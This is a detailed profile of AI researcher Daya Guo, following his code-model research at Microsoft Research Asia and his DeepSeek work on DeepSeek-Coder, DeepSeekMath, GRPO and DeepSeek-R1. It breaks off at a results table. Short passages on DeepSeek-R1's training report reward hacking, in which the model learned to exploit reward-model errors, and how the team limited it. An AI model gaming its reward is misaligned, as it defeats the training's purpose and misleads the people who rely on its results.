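# Daya Guo: from Sun Yat-sen University and Microsoft Research Asia to DeepSeek and ByteDance

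## Doctoral training and early research on code, 2014–2023

Daya Guo (郭达雅) is a Chinese AI researcher who spent his doctorate on language models for computer code and then joined DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models drew worldwide attention in early 2025. He is the first-named author of the paper on DeepSeek-R1, the model that drew most of that attention. In April 2026, the press reported that he was at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. His papers trace, with almost no gaps, the change from small models that match a function to its description to large ones that reason through mathematics.

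A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and can then write, answer questions or produce code. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns from a large body of text or code. Fine-tuning trains the pre-trained model further on a smaller set of examples that show the desired behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, and the training procedure adjusts it to make the rewarded ones more likely. The code models from Guo's doctoral years used pre-training and fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning became central to his work at DeepSeek.

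### Sun Yat-sen University and Microsoft Research Asia

Guo earned a bachelor's degree (2014–2018) and a doctorate in computer science, completed in June 2023, at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou. He did the doctorate in a joint programme with Microsoft Research Asia, Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, supervised by Jian Yin at the university and Ming Zhou at the laboratory. He interned at the laboratory from July 2017 to May 2023. Duyu Tang mentored him there until May 2020, followed by Nan Duan of the Natural Language Computing Group.

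Microsoft ran such programmes with several universities. According to Southeast University (东南大学, 2022), which took part in one, supervisors from both sides pick students late in their third undergraduate year. The students start research at the laboratory in their fourth year, spend the first doctoral year on courses at the university, and then work at the laboratory for three to four years under both supervisors. A similar scheme in Hong Kong also put coursework before research in Beijing, as CERNET reported in *HKUST, Microsoft to launch PhD joint scheme on computer science* (2005). Sun Yat-sen's terms may have differed in detail, but Guo's internship began just as his third undergraduate year ended, which fits the pattern.

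Guo reportedly met the university's publication requirement for a doctorate by his third day as a doctoral student. 字母榜精选 repeats this claim in *Why must the big tech companies compete to recruit Guo Daya?*, a Chinese column on his departure from DeepSeek, and traces it to an interview with him. The claim is plausible, since the computer-science bibliography dblp, on its page *Daya Guo*, lists him as first author of two papers at major conferences in 2018, the year he enrolled. For 2018 to 2023, dblp lists 22 conference and workshop papers, ten with Guo as first author. In 2020 he received a Microsoft Research Asia fellowship, one of twelve for doctoral students in the Asia-Pacific region. He also won Tencent's advertising algorithm competition three years running, from 2019 to 2021.

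### From questions to commands

Guo came to code by way of a neighbouring problem, semantic parsing, which means turning a sentence into a formal command that a computer can execute. At the NeurIPS conference in 2018, Guo, Tang and colleagues presented *Dialog-to-Action*, a system that answers questions in a conversation by querying a large database of facts. Suppose a user asks where the President of the United States was born, gets the answer "New York City", and goes on: "Where did he graduate from?" The system has to produce this command:

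`find(find({United States}, isPresidentOf), graduateFrom)`

The inner `find` retrieves the president, and the outer one follows the link from that person to a university. The second question refers to the president only as "he", so the system keeps a memory of the names, relations and pieces of command from the previous turn and can copy the inner `find` from there. It builds each command step by step from a grammar of 21 actions, and the grammar rules out any step that would make the command malformed.

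The training data contained questions and answers but no commands, so the team first searched for commands that returned the right answer and trained the system on those. Some of them returned the right answer only by accident, and Guo and colleagues list such "spurious" programs among their four main sources of error. DeepSeek-R1 was later trained in a similar way on a much larger scale, with rewards for a correct final answer and no prescribed method for reaching it.

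On a test set built over 12.8 million database entries, Guo's system retrieved 64% of the correct entries, compared with 42% for a version without the memory and 18% for an earlier neural network that wrote its answers directly. In the report that NIPS published on *Dialog-to-Action* (2018), a reviewer found the improvement significant but objected that the method assumes the grammar can express every question. The paper acknowledges that the grammar cannot, and gives the example of a question whose expected answer is "3 and 15".

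The step to code was short, since a program is also a formal command, only longer. In 2019 Guo was first author of an ACL conference paper on semantic parsing in context. One of its tasks was to generate source code from a description and the class that would contain the code.

### CodeBERT

CodeBERT established the line of work. Guo was the second of its eleven authors, after Zhangyin Feng of the Harbin Institute of Technology. Both names carry an asterisk, which means only that they did the work as interns at Microsoft. 字母榜精选 mistakenly calls them joint first authors, probably because of the asterisks.

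*CodeBERT* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2020) applied the training method of BERT, a 2018 Google language model, to functions in six programming languages together with their documentation. The training procedure hides 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts them from the tokens on either side. When a function and its description appear together, a hidden word in the description may be recoverable only from the code, so the model has to learn how the two relate.

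This exercise used only functions that came with documentation, about 2.1 million of them. Another 6.4 million had none. To use those as well, the team borrowed a second exercise, replaced-token detection, from work on ordinary text. It goes as follows:

1. The procedure hides some tokens, as before.
2. A small, crude language model fills each gap with something plausible. Where the code had `min`, for instance, it might put `max`.
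3. CodeBERT reads the result and classifies every token as original or replaced. If the small model happens to guess the original token, "original" is the right answer.

There were two of these small models, one for code and one for English, and the team could train the code model on code without documentation. It discarded both models after pre-training.

The main test was code search, in which a model is given a description and must find the matching function among 999 wrong ones. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for each query where the right function comes first, 1/2 where it comes second, and so on. CodeBERT scored 0.760, compared with 0.697 for RoBERTa, a text model with the same architecture, and 0.726 for RoBERTa with extra training on code alone. Most of the gain over the code-only version came from training on code and English together, since CodeBERT reached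 0.755 with gap-filling alone and the new exercise added only 0.005.

In a smaller experiment, the team hid a `min` or `max` in a piece of code and had CodeBERT choose between the two. It chose correctly 86% of the time when it could see the code on both sides. When it could see only the preceding code, as when a code editor suggests the next word, accuracy fell to 59%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

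Other researchers widely adopted CodeBERT. *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Code* (2022) counts it among the first attempts to pre-train a Transformer encoder for code. The Transformer is the network design behind nearly all current language models, and an encoder is a version that reads text but does not write it. *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* still used CodeBERT in 2025, partly because it was well known and had a lot of community support.

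CodeBERT treated a program as a string of tokens, like a sentence. It scored slightly lower on a test of describing C# snippets than an older system that used the program's syntax tree, a branching diagram of its grammar that a compiler builds. Feng and colleagues had tried feeding the tree to CodeBERT but saw no improvement on tasks that involve writing. In his next paper, Guo looked for a different kind of structure in code.

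### GraphCodeBERT and data flow

*GraphCodeBERT* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2020), which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2021, uses data flow to represent the structure of code. Guo is the first of its eighteen authors, who include both his supervisors and both his mentors. Data flow is a graph in which each node is one occurrence of a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second gets its value from the first. The argument for using it is that variable names are unreliable. A programmer may call a variable `v`, which is uninformative, but its meaning is fairly clear if its value comes from `max_value` and `min_value`. The graph is also much smaller than a syntax tree, and it stays the same under different grammars that would produce different trees for the same code.

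A three-line example, adapted from one in the paper, shows what the graph adds. The lines are the body of a Python function that receives a list of numbers under the name `array`:

```
a = np.sum(array)
b = np.mean(array)
return a
```

Numbered in order of appearance, the variables are array1 in the function's header, a2 and array3 on the first line, b4 and array5 on the second, and a6 on the third. `np` is not counted because it only names a software library. In an assignment, an arrow runs from each variable on the right of the equals sign to the one on the left, which gives array3 → a2 and array5 → b4. Both later uses of `array` take their value from the header, so there are also arrows array1 → array3 and array1 → array5. The returned value comes from the first line, so the last arrow is a2 → a6.

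Traced backwards from the end, the arrows form the chain a6, a2, array3, array1, which passes through the sum, so the function returns a sum. No arrow leads out of b4, so the mean is unused. Changing the last line to `return b` alters only one letter, but the chain from the returned value then passes through the mean, and a comment describing the result as the sum becomes false.

To get the graph into the model, the team appended the list of variables to the input, after the comment and the code. Each variable thus occurs twice, once as a token in the code and once as a node. The arrows enter through attention, the operation by which a Transformer lets each token draw on others. For every pair of tokens the model computes a score, converts the scores into weights, and mixes the tokens' vectors in those proportions:

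softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M) V

Q, K and V are tables of numbers that the model computes from the tokens, and d is the length of a row in K. M is a mask with one entry for each pair. An entry of 0 leaves the score unchanged, and an entry of minus infinity forces the weight to zero. In GraphCodeBERT, comment and code tokens may attend to one another freely. A node may attend to another node only if an arrow runs from the other node to it, and nodes and code tokens may attend to each other only where they stand for the same occurrence of a variable. In the example, a6 can attend to itself, to a2 and to the `a` in the third line of code, but not to b4.

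Pre-training combined three tasks. The first was BERT's gap-filling. The second, edge prediction, hid the arrows of 20% of the nodes and had the model work out which pairs an arrow should connect. For example, it might hide a2 → a6 and mix that pair with unconnected pairs. The third, node alignment, hid the links between nodes and code. The node a6 has two identical-looking candidates in the text, the `a` in line one and the `a` in line three. Since the value of a6 comes from a2, the match must be the one in line three. The model started from CodeBERT's trained weights and trained for about 83 hours on 32 graphics processors.

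Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned it for four kinds of task and compared it with CodeBERT:

| Task | Measure | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code search | Mean reciprocal rank | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| Finding code that does the same thing | F1 (combines precision and recall) | 0.941 | 0.950 |
| Translation, Java to C# | Accuracy | 59.0% | 59.4% |
| Translation, C# to Java | Accuracy | 58.8% | 58.8% |
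| Bug fixing, small set | Accuracy | 16.4% | 17.3% |
| Bug fixing, medium set | Accuracy | 5.2% | 9.1% |

The search scores are lower than in the CodeBERT paper because the model now had to search the whole collection of functions rather than a thousand at a time. The improvement is mostly small, though it is largest for the harder bug-fixing set and absent in one direction of translation. An earlier system that also used data flow had already scored 0.95 at finding equivalent code.

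To measure how much data flow contributed to GraphCodeBERT's performance, the team ran ablations, which remove parts of a model or its training and measure the effect. The code search score fell from 0.713 to 0.707 without edge prediction, to 0.703 without node alignment, and to 0.693 without any data flow. The last figure is identical to CodeBERT's own score, and the two models' results also match to three decimals in each of the six programming languages. A model trained on 200,000 further batches would be unlikely to produce identical numbers, so the team most likely reused CodeBERT's results as the "no data flow" case. If so, the comparison cannot show how much of the gain over CodeBERT came from the data-flow graph and how much from longer training. The other two ablations do not have this problem, and they indicate that edge prediction added about 0.006 to the score and node alignment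 about 0.010.

Some evidence supports this idea. In Python, variable nodes made up 19% of the input but received 32% of the attention from the token that the model uses to summarise it. Data flow improved search at every input length, while syntax trees, which the team also tried, made it worse on short inputs. For the small function above, GraphCodeBERT gave a probability of 0.66 that the comment "Return sum value of an array" was correct. When the last line was changed to `return b`, the probability fell to 0.46, just below the 0.5 threshold, correctly rejecting the comment. The version without data flow gave 0.87 and 0.86, so it still accepted the comment after the change. The team picked this one example, so it is more an illustration than proof.

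### UniXcoder and LongCoder

Microsoft's *AI for Code* page presents CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder as successive models of a single project. The first two read code in both directions at once, which suits search but not writing, where only the preceding text is available. In *UniXcoder*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2022) built one model for both tasks. It has a single set of weights, and a short prefix and a change of attention mask switch it between three modes, in which tokens attend to all the others, only the earlier ones, or a mixture of the two. Guo and colleagues also returned to the syntax tree, flattening it into a sequence from which the tree can be rebuilt exactly. On a new test, finding functions that solve the same problem across Ruby, Python and Java with no fine-tuning, UniXcoder scored 20.5 out of 100 against GraphCodeBERT's 9.2. Pre-training without comments cut that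 to 12.8 and pre-training without trees to 17.1, so plain English helped more than syntax did. The trees did not help on tasks that involve writing, and CodeT5, a model about twice the size, still wrote slightly better summaries. Guo is the first of six authors. Ming Zhou, also on the paper, had by then left Microsoft for Langboat Technology.

The last model of Guo's doctorate, *LongCoder* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2023), was designed for long code files. About a quarter of Python files on GitHub exceed 2,048 tokens, and the computation required for ordinary attention grows with the square of the input length. Guo, Xu and colleagues found that over 90% of the attention in an existing model fell within 256 tokens, so they limited each token to attending to a short window of preceding tokens. They added two kinds of token to carry information from outside that window. "Bridge" tokens, placed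 at regular intervals, condense the preceding stretch of code and are available to all later tokens. "Memory" tokens keep imports and the definitions of functions and classes available throughout the file. With this design, computation grows in proportion to input length. Guo and Canwen Xu, of the University of California, San Diego, contributed equally, with Guo listed first.

LongCoder completed 17.9% of the missing Python lines exactly, against 16.6% for UniXcoder. OpenAI's Codex, which had 12 billion parameters to LongCoder's 150 million, completed 39.7%. Guo and colleagues warned that Codex and LongCoder were not directly comparable, since Codex had probably seen the test files during training, but the size of the gap was a fair sign of the field's direction. General language models have since taken over code search, completion, translation and repair, working from plain instructions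 without separate fine-tuning for each task.

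## DeepSeek-Coder and the mathematics models, 2023–2024

Guo joined DeepSeek in July 2023, the month it was founded and a month after he finished his doctorate. The company grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades using computer models. Liang Wenfeng, who studied AI at Zhejiang University, co-founded the fund in 2015 and is DeepSeek's founder and chief executive. According to *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), the fund had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 processors by 2021, which was commonly considered the minimum for training a large model from scratch.

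Liang told 于 that DeepSeek would concentrate on research and leave applications to others. He valued ability over experience, and filled most core technical posts at High-Flyer with people no more than two years out of university. In a second interview, in July 2024, he said the team behind DeepSeek's V2 model consisted of new graduates, late-stage doctoral students and people a few years into their careers, none of whom had returned from overseas. In Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war* (2025), Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney likewise said the core team came almost entirely from Chinese universities. Guo also earned his degrees in China, although he did his doctoral research at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory.

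### DeepSeek-Coder

DeepSeek released its first code models in November 2023 and the paper on them in January 2024. *DeepSeek-Coder* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes models in three sizes, with 1.3, 6.7 and 33 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The largest was 220 times the size of LongCoder, Guo's last doctoral model. The team trained each of the three models from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, of which 87% were code in 87 programming languages, 10% English text about programming and 3% general Chinese text.

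GraphCodeBERT took a graph of the program's variables as input along with its code. DeepSeek-Coder is a Transformer that reads only plain text from left to right, without such a graph or a syntax tree, so it had to learn how the parts of a program fit together from its training text. Much of the work therefore went into preparing that text.

The team collected public projects created on GitHub before February 2023 and discarded about two-thirds of the data with simple rules, such as a limit on line length. Earlier code models had mostly trained on single files in no particular order. Programs are spread over many files that use one another's functions, so Guo and colleagues ordered each project's files by dependence. They searched each file for commands such as Python's `import`, which show what other files it relies on. The sorting procedure then repeatedly picks the file that relies on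 the fewest files not yet placed.

Suppose a project has three files. `main.py` imports `model.py` and `utils.py`, and `model.py` imports `utils.py`. The import counts start at 2 for `main.py`, 1 for `model.py` and 0 for `utils.py`, so `utils.py` goes first. That lowers the other two counts to 1 and 0, so `model.py` goes second and `main.py` last. The language model therefore processes an imported function before any call to it in `main.py`. A textbook sort accepts only files with a count of zero, so it cannot continue when two files import each other. The team avoided this by taking the file with the lowest count. They joined the sorted files into one long training example, with a comment at the top of each file giving its location.

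They also removed near-duplicates by comparing whole projects, since deleting single duplicate files would have left projects incomplete. The team used a compiler and a quality-scoring model to remove broken or unreadable code. They deleted code that shared a run of ten words or symbols with the main benchmarks, to keep test questions out of the training data. About 800 gigabytes remained, in 603 million files.

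Guo and colleagues tested whether project-level training helped by training another version of the model on single files and comparing how well the two versions completed code that depends on another file. When given relevant excerpts from other files, the project-trained model completed 16.2% of C# cases exactly, against 14.5% for the single-file version. The gain was about one percentage point in Java and TypeScript and 0.1 points in Python. Guo and colleagues call the improvement significant in the paper's introduction, which somewhat overstates these results. But the test may have understated the benefit, because it allowed only 512 tokens from other files, while DeepSeek-Coder could handle about 16,000 tokens in all.

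The second feature of the training was filling gaps. Programmers often insert a line in the middle of existing code, and the CodeBERT experiment with `min` and `max` had already shown how much a model loses without the code that follows. The remedy, which Guo and colleagues took from earlier work, is to rearrange the training text. Take this function:

```
def mean(xs):
    total = sum(xs)
    return total / len(xs)
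```

The procedure might cut out the second line and move it to the end. The model then reads the first line, a marker for the gap, the third line, another marker and finally the missing line, which it learns to predict. It still generates code from left to right, but when it reaches the missing line it has the code on both sides as context. In a trial with the smallest model, rearranging every file gave the best gap-filling and the worst ordinary completion. The team chose to rearrange half of the files.

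After pre-training, the team fine-tuned versions of the models to follow instructions. The usual tests were HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and MBPP, which has 500. A model solves a problem if its code passes the test cases. They also translated HumanEval from Python into seven other languages.

| Model | Parameters | HumanEval, Python | HumanEval, eight languages | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
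| StarCoder, base | 16 billion | 31.7% | 28.0% | 42.8% |
| CodeLlama, base | 34 billion | 48.2% | 41.0% | 55.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, base | 6.7 billion | 49.4% | 44.7% | 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, base | 33 billion | 56.1% | 50.3% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, fine-tuned | 33 billion | 79.3% | 69.2% | 70.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | undisclosed | 76.2% | 64.9% | 70.8% |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 84.1% | 76.5% | 80.0% |

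StarCoder and Meta's CodeLlama were the leading open code models of 2023, and one DeepSeek-Coder model beat a CodeLlama model five times its size. DeepSeek-Coder scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo on HumanEval and slightly lower on MBPP, while GPT-4 stayed ahead on both. LongCoder had trailed OpenAI's 12-billion-parameter Codex badly. On HumanEval, even the smallest DeepSeek-Coder (34.8%) scored slightly higher than a 12-billion-parameter Codex model (33.5%).

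On harder problems, DeepSeek-Coder fell further behind the best closed model. The fine-tuned 33-billion-parameter model solved 27.8% of 180 problems from recent LeetCode programming contests, compared with 23.3% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 40.6% for GPT-4-Turbo. Guo and colleagues chose problems published after they had collected their code, but noticed that both DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-4-Turbo did better on those from July and August 2023 than on later ones. They warned that some of the older problems might have leaked into the training data. DeepSeek-Coder did not lead the open models for long, and the survey *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Source Code Analysis* (2025) ranked Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B above it.

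The paper has thirteen authors, with Liang last. Stars mark Guo and Qihao Zhu of Peking University as core contributors, DeepSeek's label for those who did the main work. According to a footnote, the two are listed alphabetically, so Guo's being listed first does not mean that he did more than Zhu.

### DeepSeekMath

The DeepSeek-Coder paper ends with an experiment that led towards mathematics. The team trained DeepSeek's general language model with 7 billion parameters on another 2 trillion tokens, mostly code, to produce DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5. This model was slightly worse at programming than the DeepSeek-Coder model with 6.7 billion parameters. But when writing programs to compute the answers, it solved 24.7% of the MATH collection of competition problems, compared with 19.2% for the earlier model.

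DeepSeekMath, released in February 2024, started from v1.5. Its first author, Zhihong Shao, took his doctorate at Tsinghua University under Minlie Huang, according to Tech Buzz China's *SHAO Zhihong (邵智宏)* (2026), and did this work as an intern at DeepSeek. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether learning to program first makes a model better at mathematics. They trained one model on 400 billion tokens of code and another on the same amount of general text, then trained both on 150 billion tokens of mathematics. The model that began with code solved 21.9% of a set of school word problems, against 19.1% for the other, and scored 15.3% on MATH, against 14.4%. The differences are small and come from models with only 1.3 billion parameters, but the model that began with code also scored higher when both could use Python.

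Most of the gain over earlier open models came from data. The team needed mathematical text in quantity and found it in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web:

1. They trained a simple classifier on 500,000 pages from an existing mathematical collection and 500,000 ordinary web pages.
2. The classifier ranked the archive's pages, and the team kept those that looked most mathematical.
3. Where it had picked out more than a tenth of a website's pages, people marked the mathematical parts of the site by hand. Pages there that the classifier had missed became new training examples for it.
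4. The team repeated the search until a fourth round found almost nothing new.

DeepSeekMath's 7-billion-parameter base model was trained on 35.5 million web pages, or 120 billion tokens, along with other text. It solved 36.2% of the problems in the MATH benchmark, compared with 33.6% for Google's 540-billion-parameter Minerva. Fine-tuning on worked solutions raised DeepSeekMath's score to 46.8%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 51.7%. No open model had previously passed 50% without using a calculator or similar tool, or taking a vote over many answers. GPT-4 scored 52.9% and Google's Gemini Ultra 53.2%.

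### How GRPO works

The reinforcement learning used a new method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which matters more to Guo's later work than the score does. A raw reward is hard to interpret because nearly any answer to an easy question gets a high one. Training therefore needs a baseline, the reward expected for that question. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the baseline.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard method, gets the baseline from a second neural network called the value model. This network is usually about as large as the language model and must be trained alongside it. Its task is also difficult because it must estimate at every token how well the answer will turn out, while the reward normally arrives only at the end.

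GRPO does without the value model. The language model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer i receives a reward rᵢ. The group's own average serves as the baseline, and the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread. Every token in an answer gets the advantage of that answer.

Suppose the model answers a question four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean reward is 0.25, which puts the right answer 0.75 above the mean and each wrong answer 0.25 below it. The average of the squared differences is 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.433. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives an advantage of about 1.73 for the right answer and about −0.58 for each wrong one. Training makes the tokens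 of the first answer more likely and those of the others less likely, weighting the right answer three times as heavily as each wrong one.

(Dividing by three instead of four when averaging the squares, as statisticians often do for samples, would give 1.5 and −0.5.)

If three answers are right and one is wrong, each right answer instead gets 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73, so the rarer outcome counts for more. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. GRPO therefore works best on questions that the model can solve some of the time.

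Two safeguards keep the model from changing too fast. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Training then maximises the average over all tokens of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A) − βD

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, making a token of the right answer 20% more likely raises the first term from 1.73 to 2.08, and making it even more likely adds nothing. D measures how far the model has drifted from a fixed reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting. PPO uses the same clip but usually subtracts the drift penalty from the reward. GRPO keeps the penalty separate from the reward, so the advantage stays as simple as in the example. In the DeepSeekMath run, the clip can't have had much effect, because the team updated the model only once after each round of answers, when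 ρ was still 1.

GRPO saves the memory and computation that a value model would need, but it requires many answers per question. Shao and colleagues sampled 64. They did not report a PPO run on the same model, so the paper does not show which method gives better results for the same computing budget. GRPO did beat a simpler method that reinforces correct answers but does not penalise wrong ones. Scoring each step of a solution, rather than only the whole, improved results further.

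DeepSeekMath scored each answer with a separate reward model, trained on judgements of whether answers were correct, instead of using the ones and zeros of the example. The roughly 144,000 questions came from two English collections, but results also improved on a Chinese test, from 84.6% to 88.8%.

Shao and colleagues then examined what reinforcement learning had improved. When the model answered a question many times, its most common answer was right more often than before, but the share of questions with at least one right answer did not rise. The model had become more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, and they found no sign that it could solve new ones. They suspected this was partly because the reinforcement learning used questions the model had already seen during fine-tuning.

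GRPO has since spread well beyond DeepSeek. In a 2026 ACL conference paper, Fu, Lin and colleagues call it a standard algorithm, though they describe this kind of training as still fragile.

Guo is the last of the paper's eleven authors and one of four core contributors, with Shao, Peiyi Wang and Zhu. The other three were interns at the time. In many fields the last author is the person who supervised the work, which would fit Guo as the only staff member among the four, but the paper does not explain the author order. Palomar (2025), in *My former PhD student Junxiao Song pushing the limits with DeepSeek*, attributes the invention of GRPO to Song, the fifth author, and Guo's listing as a core contributor does not show that he invented it.

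### DeepSeek-Prover and DeepSeek-Coder-V2

A correct final answer can come from faulty reasoning, a problem Guo had met in 2018 with "spurious" programs. Formal proofs written in Lean, a language for mathematics, can avoid this problem because a computer checks every step. But few people write Lean, so there was little training data. In *DeepSeek-Prover*, Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024) had a version of DeepSeekMath translate about 870,000 competition and exercise problems into Lean and then try to prove them. Some translations contained contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. To find these, the team had the model try to prove a plain falsehood from each statement's assumptions, and discarded the statement if it succeeded. At least a fifth of the remaining statements were wrong, so the model tried to prove each statement and its negation at the same time, stopping when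 either attempt worked. Lean checked the proofs, and the team trained the model on the correct ones, then repeated the process with the improved model.

The process yielded 8 million formal statements with proofs. On miniF2F, a test of school and competition mathematics, DeepSeek-Prover proved 46.3% of the problems within 64 attempts each, compared with 23.0% for GPT-4. It also proved 5 of 148 problems at International Mathematical Olympiad level, while GPT-4 proved none. Huajian Xin, of DeepSeek and Sun Yat-sen University, is the first of the paper's nine authors, and Guo is the second. The paper does not mark core contributors, though Guo counts himself as one. Colleagues continued this work in 2025. In dblp's listing, Guo is seventeenth of eighteen authors on DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and is absent from DeepSeekMath-V2, which appeared that November with Shao as first author.

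DeepSeek-Coder-V2, from June 2024, combined code and mathematics. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Coder-V2*, started from a partly trained copy of the general model DeepSeek-V2 and trained it on another 6 trillion tokens, 60% of them code, 10% mathematics and 30% ordinary text. They reused DeepSeekMath's method of searching the web for training data and increased the number of programming languages covered to 338. The larger of two versions had 236 billion parameters but used only 21 billion for each token, because its mixture-of-experts design sends each token through a small part of the network. The model could take in 128,000 tokens at once, eight times as many as its predecessor.

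The team also applied GRPO to programming. Running a program against test cases gives a reward of 1 or 0, but some problems had too few tests to catch every mistake. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a reward model on the test results and used its scores instead, which worked better on their in-house set of LeetCode problems. The finished model scored 90.2% on HumanEval, compared with 88.2% for GPT-4-Turbo and 91.0% for the newer GPT-4o. On MATH it scored 75.7%, compared with 51.7% for DeepSeekMath four months earlier and 76.6% for GPT-4o. Guo is second among the paper's 39 authors, after Zhu, and both are marked as core contributors, as are Shao and Dejian Yang.

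## DeepSeek-R1 and Guo's part in it, 2025

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, seven months after DeepSeek-Coder-V2. The company trained it with GRPO, which it had also used for DeepSeekMath, though R1 was almost a hundred times the size. DeepSeek-AI published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) with the model. Nature published a peer-reviewed version that September, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), and DeepSeek revised its own version in January 2026. R1 was the first widely known large language model to go through formal peer review, according to *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*, a post by a critic of the study's rigour and claims.

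The paper describes two main models. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. It used both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train R1, the version meant for users.

### Training R1-Zero

R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek had pre-trained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens but had not fine-tuned it. A short prompt template required the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own pair of tags, but did not specify how to reason.

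The reward had two equally weighted parts. The first was for a correct answer, which Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes as scoring 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. In mathematics, the model had to put its result in a fixed place, such as a box, where a program could compare it with the known answer. In programming, the team ran the code against test cases. The second part was for using the tags properly, and neither part scored the content of the reasoning itself.

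This was a change from DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which had both used a trained reward model. The R1 team found that in long training runs the language model learns to exploit a reward model's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. They also gave up scoring each step of a solution, which had helped DeepSeekMath, because steps in general reasoning are hard to define and check. They tried searching through possible solutions, as Google DeepMind's Go programs do, but this failed because text can continue in far more ways than a board game can.

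The team skipped fine-tuning because they suspected that human solutions would limit the model. Written solutions often leave out the checking and rethinking behind them, so a model that imitates them may never learn to check or rethink its own work.

Each training step used 32 questions, with a GRPO group of 16 answers to each, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average score of human competitors. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The January 2025 paper reported 71.0% for a single answer, but Nature Asia's summary of the Nature version also gives 77.9%.

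As the score rose, the answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this growth "solely" to the model's own adaptation. That explanation fits the steady growth through most of the run, but at step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and score jumped.

The best-known passage in the paper shows an intermediate version of the model working on the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squares both sides twice, gets a fourth-degree equation, then stops and writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then starts again from the original equation. DeepSeek presents this as a sign that the model had learned to reconsider its work, and the word "wait" did suddenly become more common during training. But the example is weak evidence that reconsidering helped, because the second attempt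 also begins by squaring both sides and the printed text ends before any answer.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, and the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same answer, probably because most of its pre-training text was in those two languages. It was also weak at tasks its reinforcement learning didn't cover, such as writing and open-ended questions.

Worked examples were absent only from the training after pre-training. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the base model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including written-out reasoning, so it could produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. Some web pages in its training data also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it did not include on purpose. In *Secrets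 of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Gibney (2025) quotes Lewis Tunstall, who reviewed the Nature paper and thought the evidence was by then "fairly clear" that pure reinforcement learning could produce very high performance.

### GRPO against PPO

The Nature supplement also compares GRPO with the older method, PPO, which the DeepSeekMath paper did not do. The team trained a 16-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder-V2 on MATH problems with each method. PPO did considerably worse with λ at its usual value of 0.95. This setting controls how far PPO relies on the value model's predictions partway through an answer. With λ raised to 1, PPO came close to GRPO. So GRPO's main advantage in this test was that it needed less tuning and no value model. PPO may also discourage long answers, since its drift penalties add up token by token.

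The clip in GRPO's formula had hardly mattered in DeepSeekMath, but it mattered in R1 because the team generated 8,192 answers at a time and updated the model 16 times before generating more. By the later updates, the model differed from the version that had generated the answers. For R1's first round of reinforcement learning, the team set ε to 10, so a token in a better-than-average answer could become 11 times as likely before the clip took effect. Lower values discarded the training signal from too many tokens, and higher ones risked making training unstable.

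### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages, also starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base:

1. The team fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of long, readable reasoning. The sources included R1-Zero's own answers, which people then cleaned up.
2. They applied reinforcement learning as for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.
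3. They used the resulting model to generate solutions and kept about 600,000 that were correct and readable. They added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the base model afresh on the whole set.
4. A last round of reinforcement learning covered all kinds of request. Rules still scored the reasoning tasks, while reward models scored general answers for helpfulness and safety. The team used these preference scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking.

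The revised paper gives results after each stage:

| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
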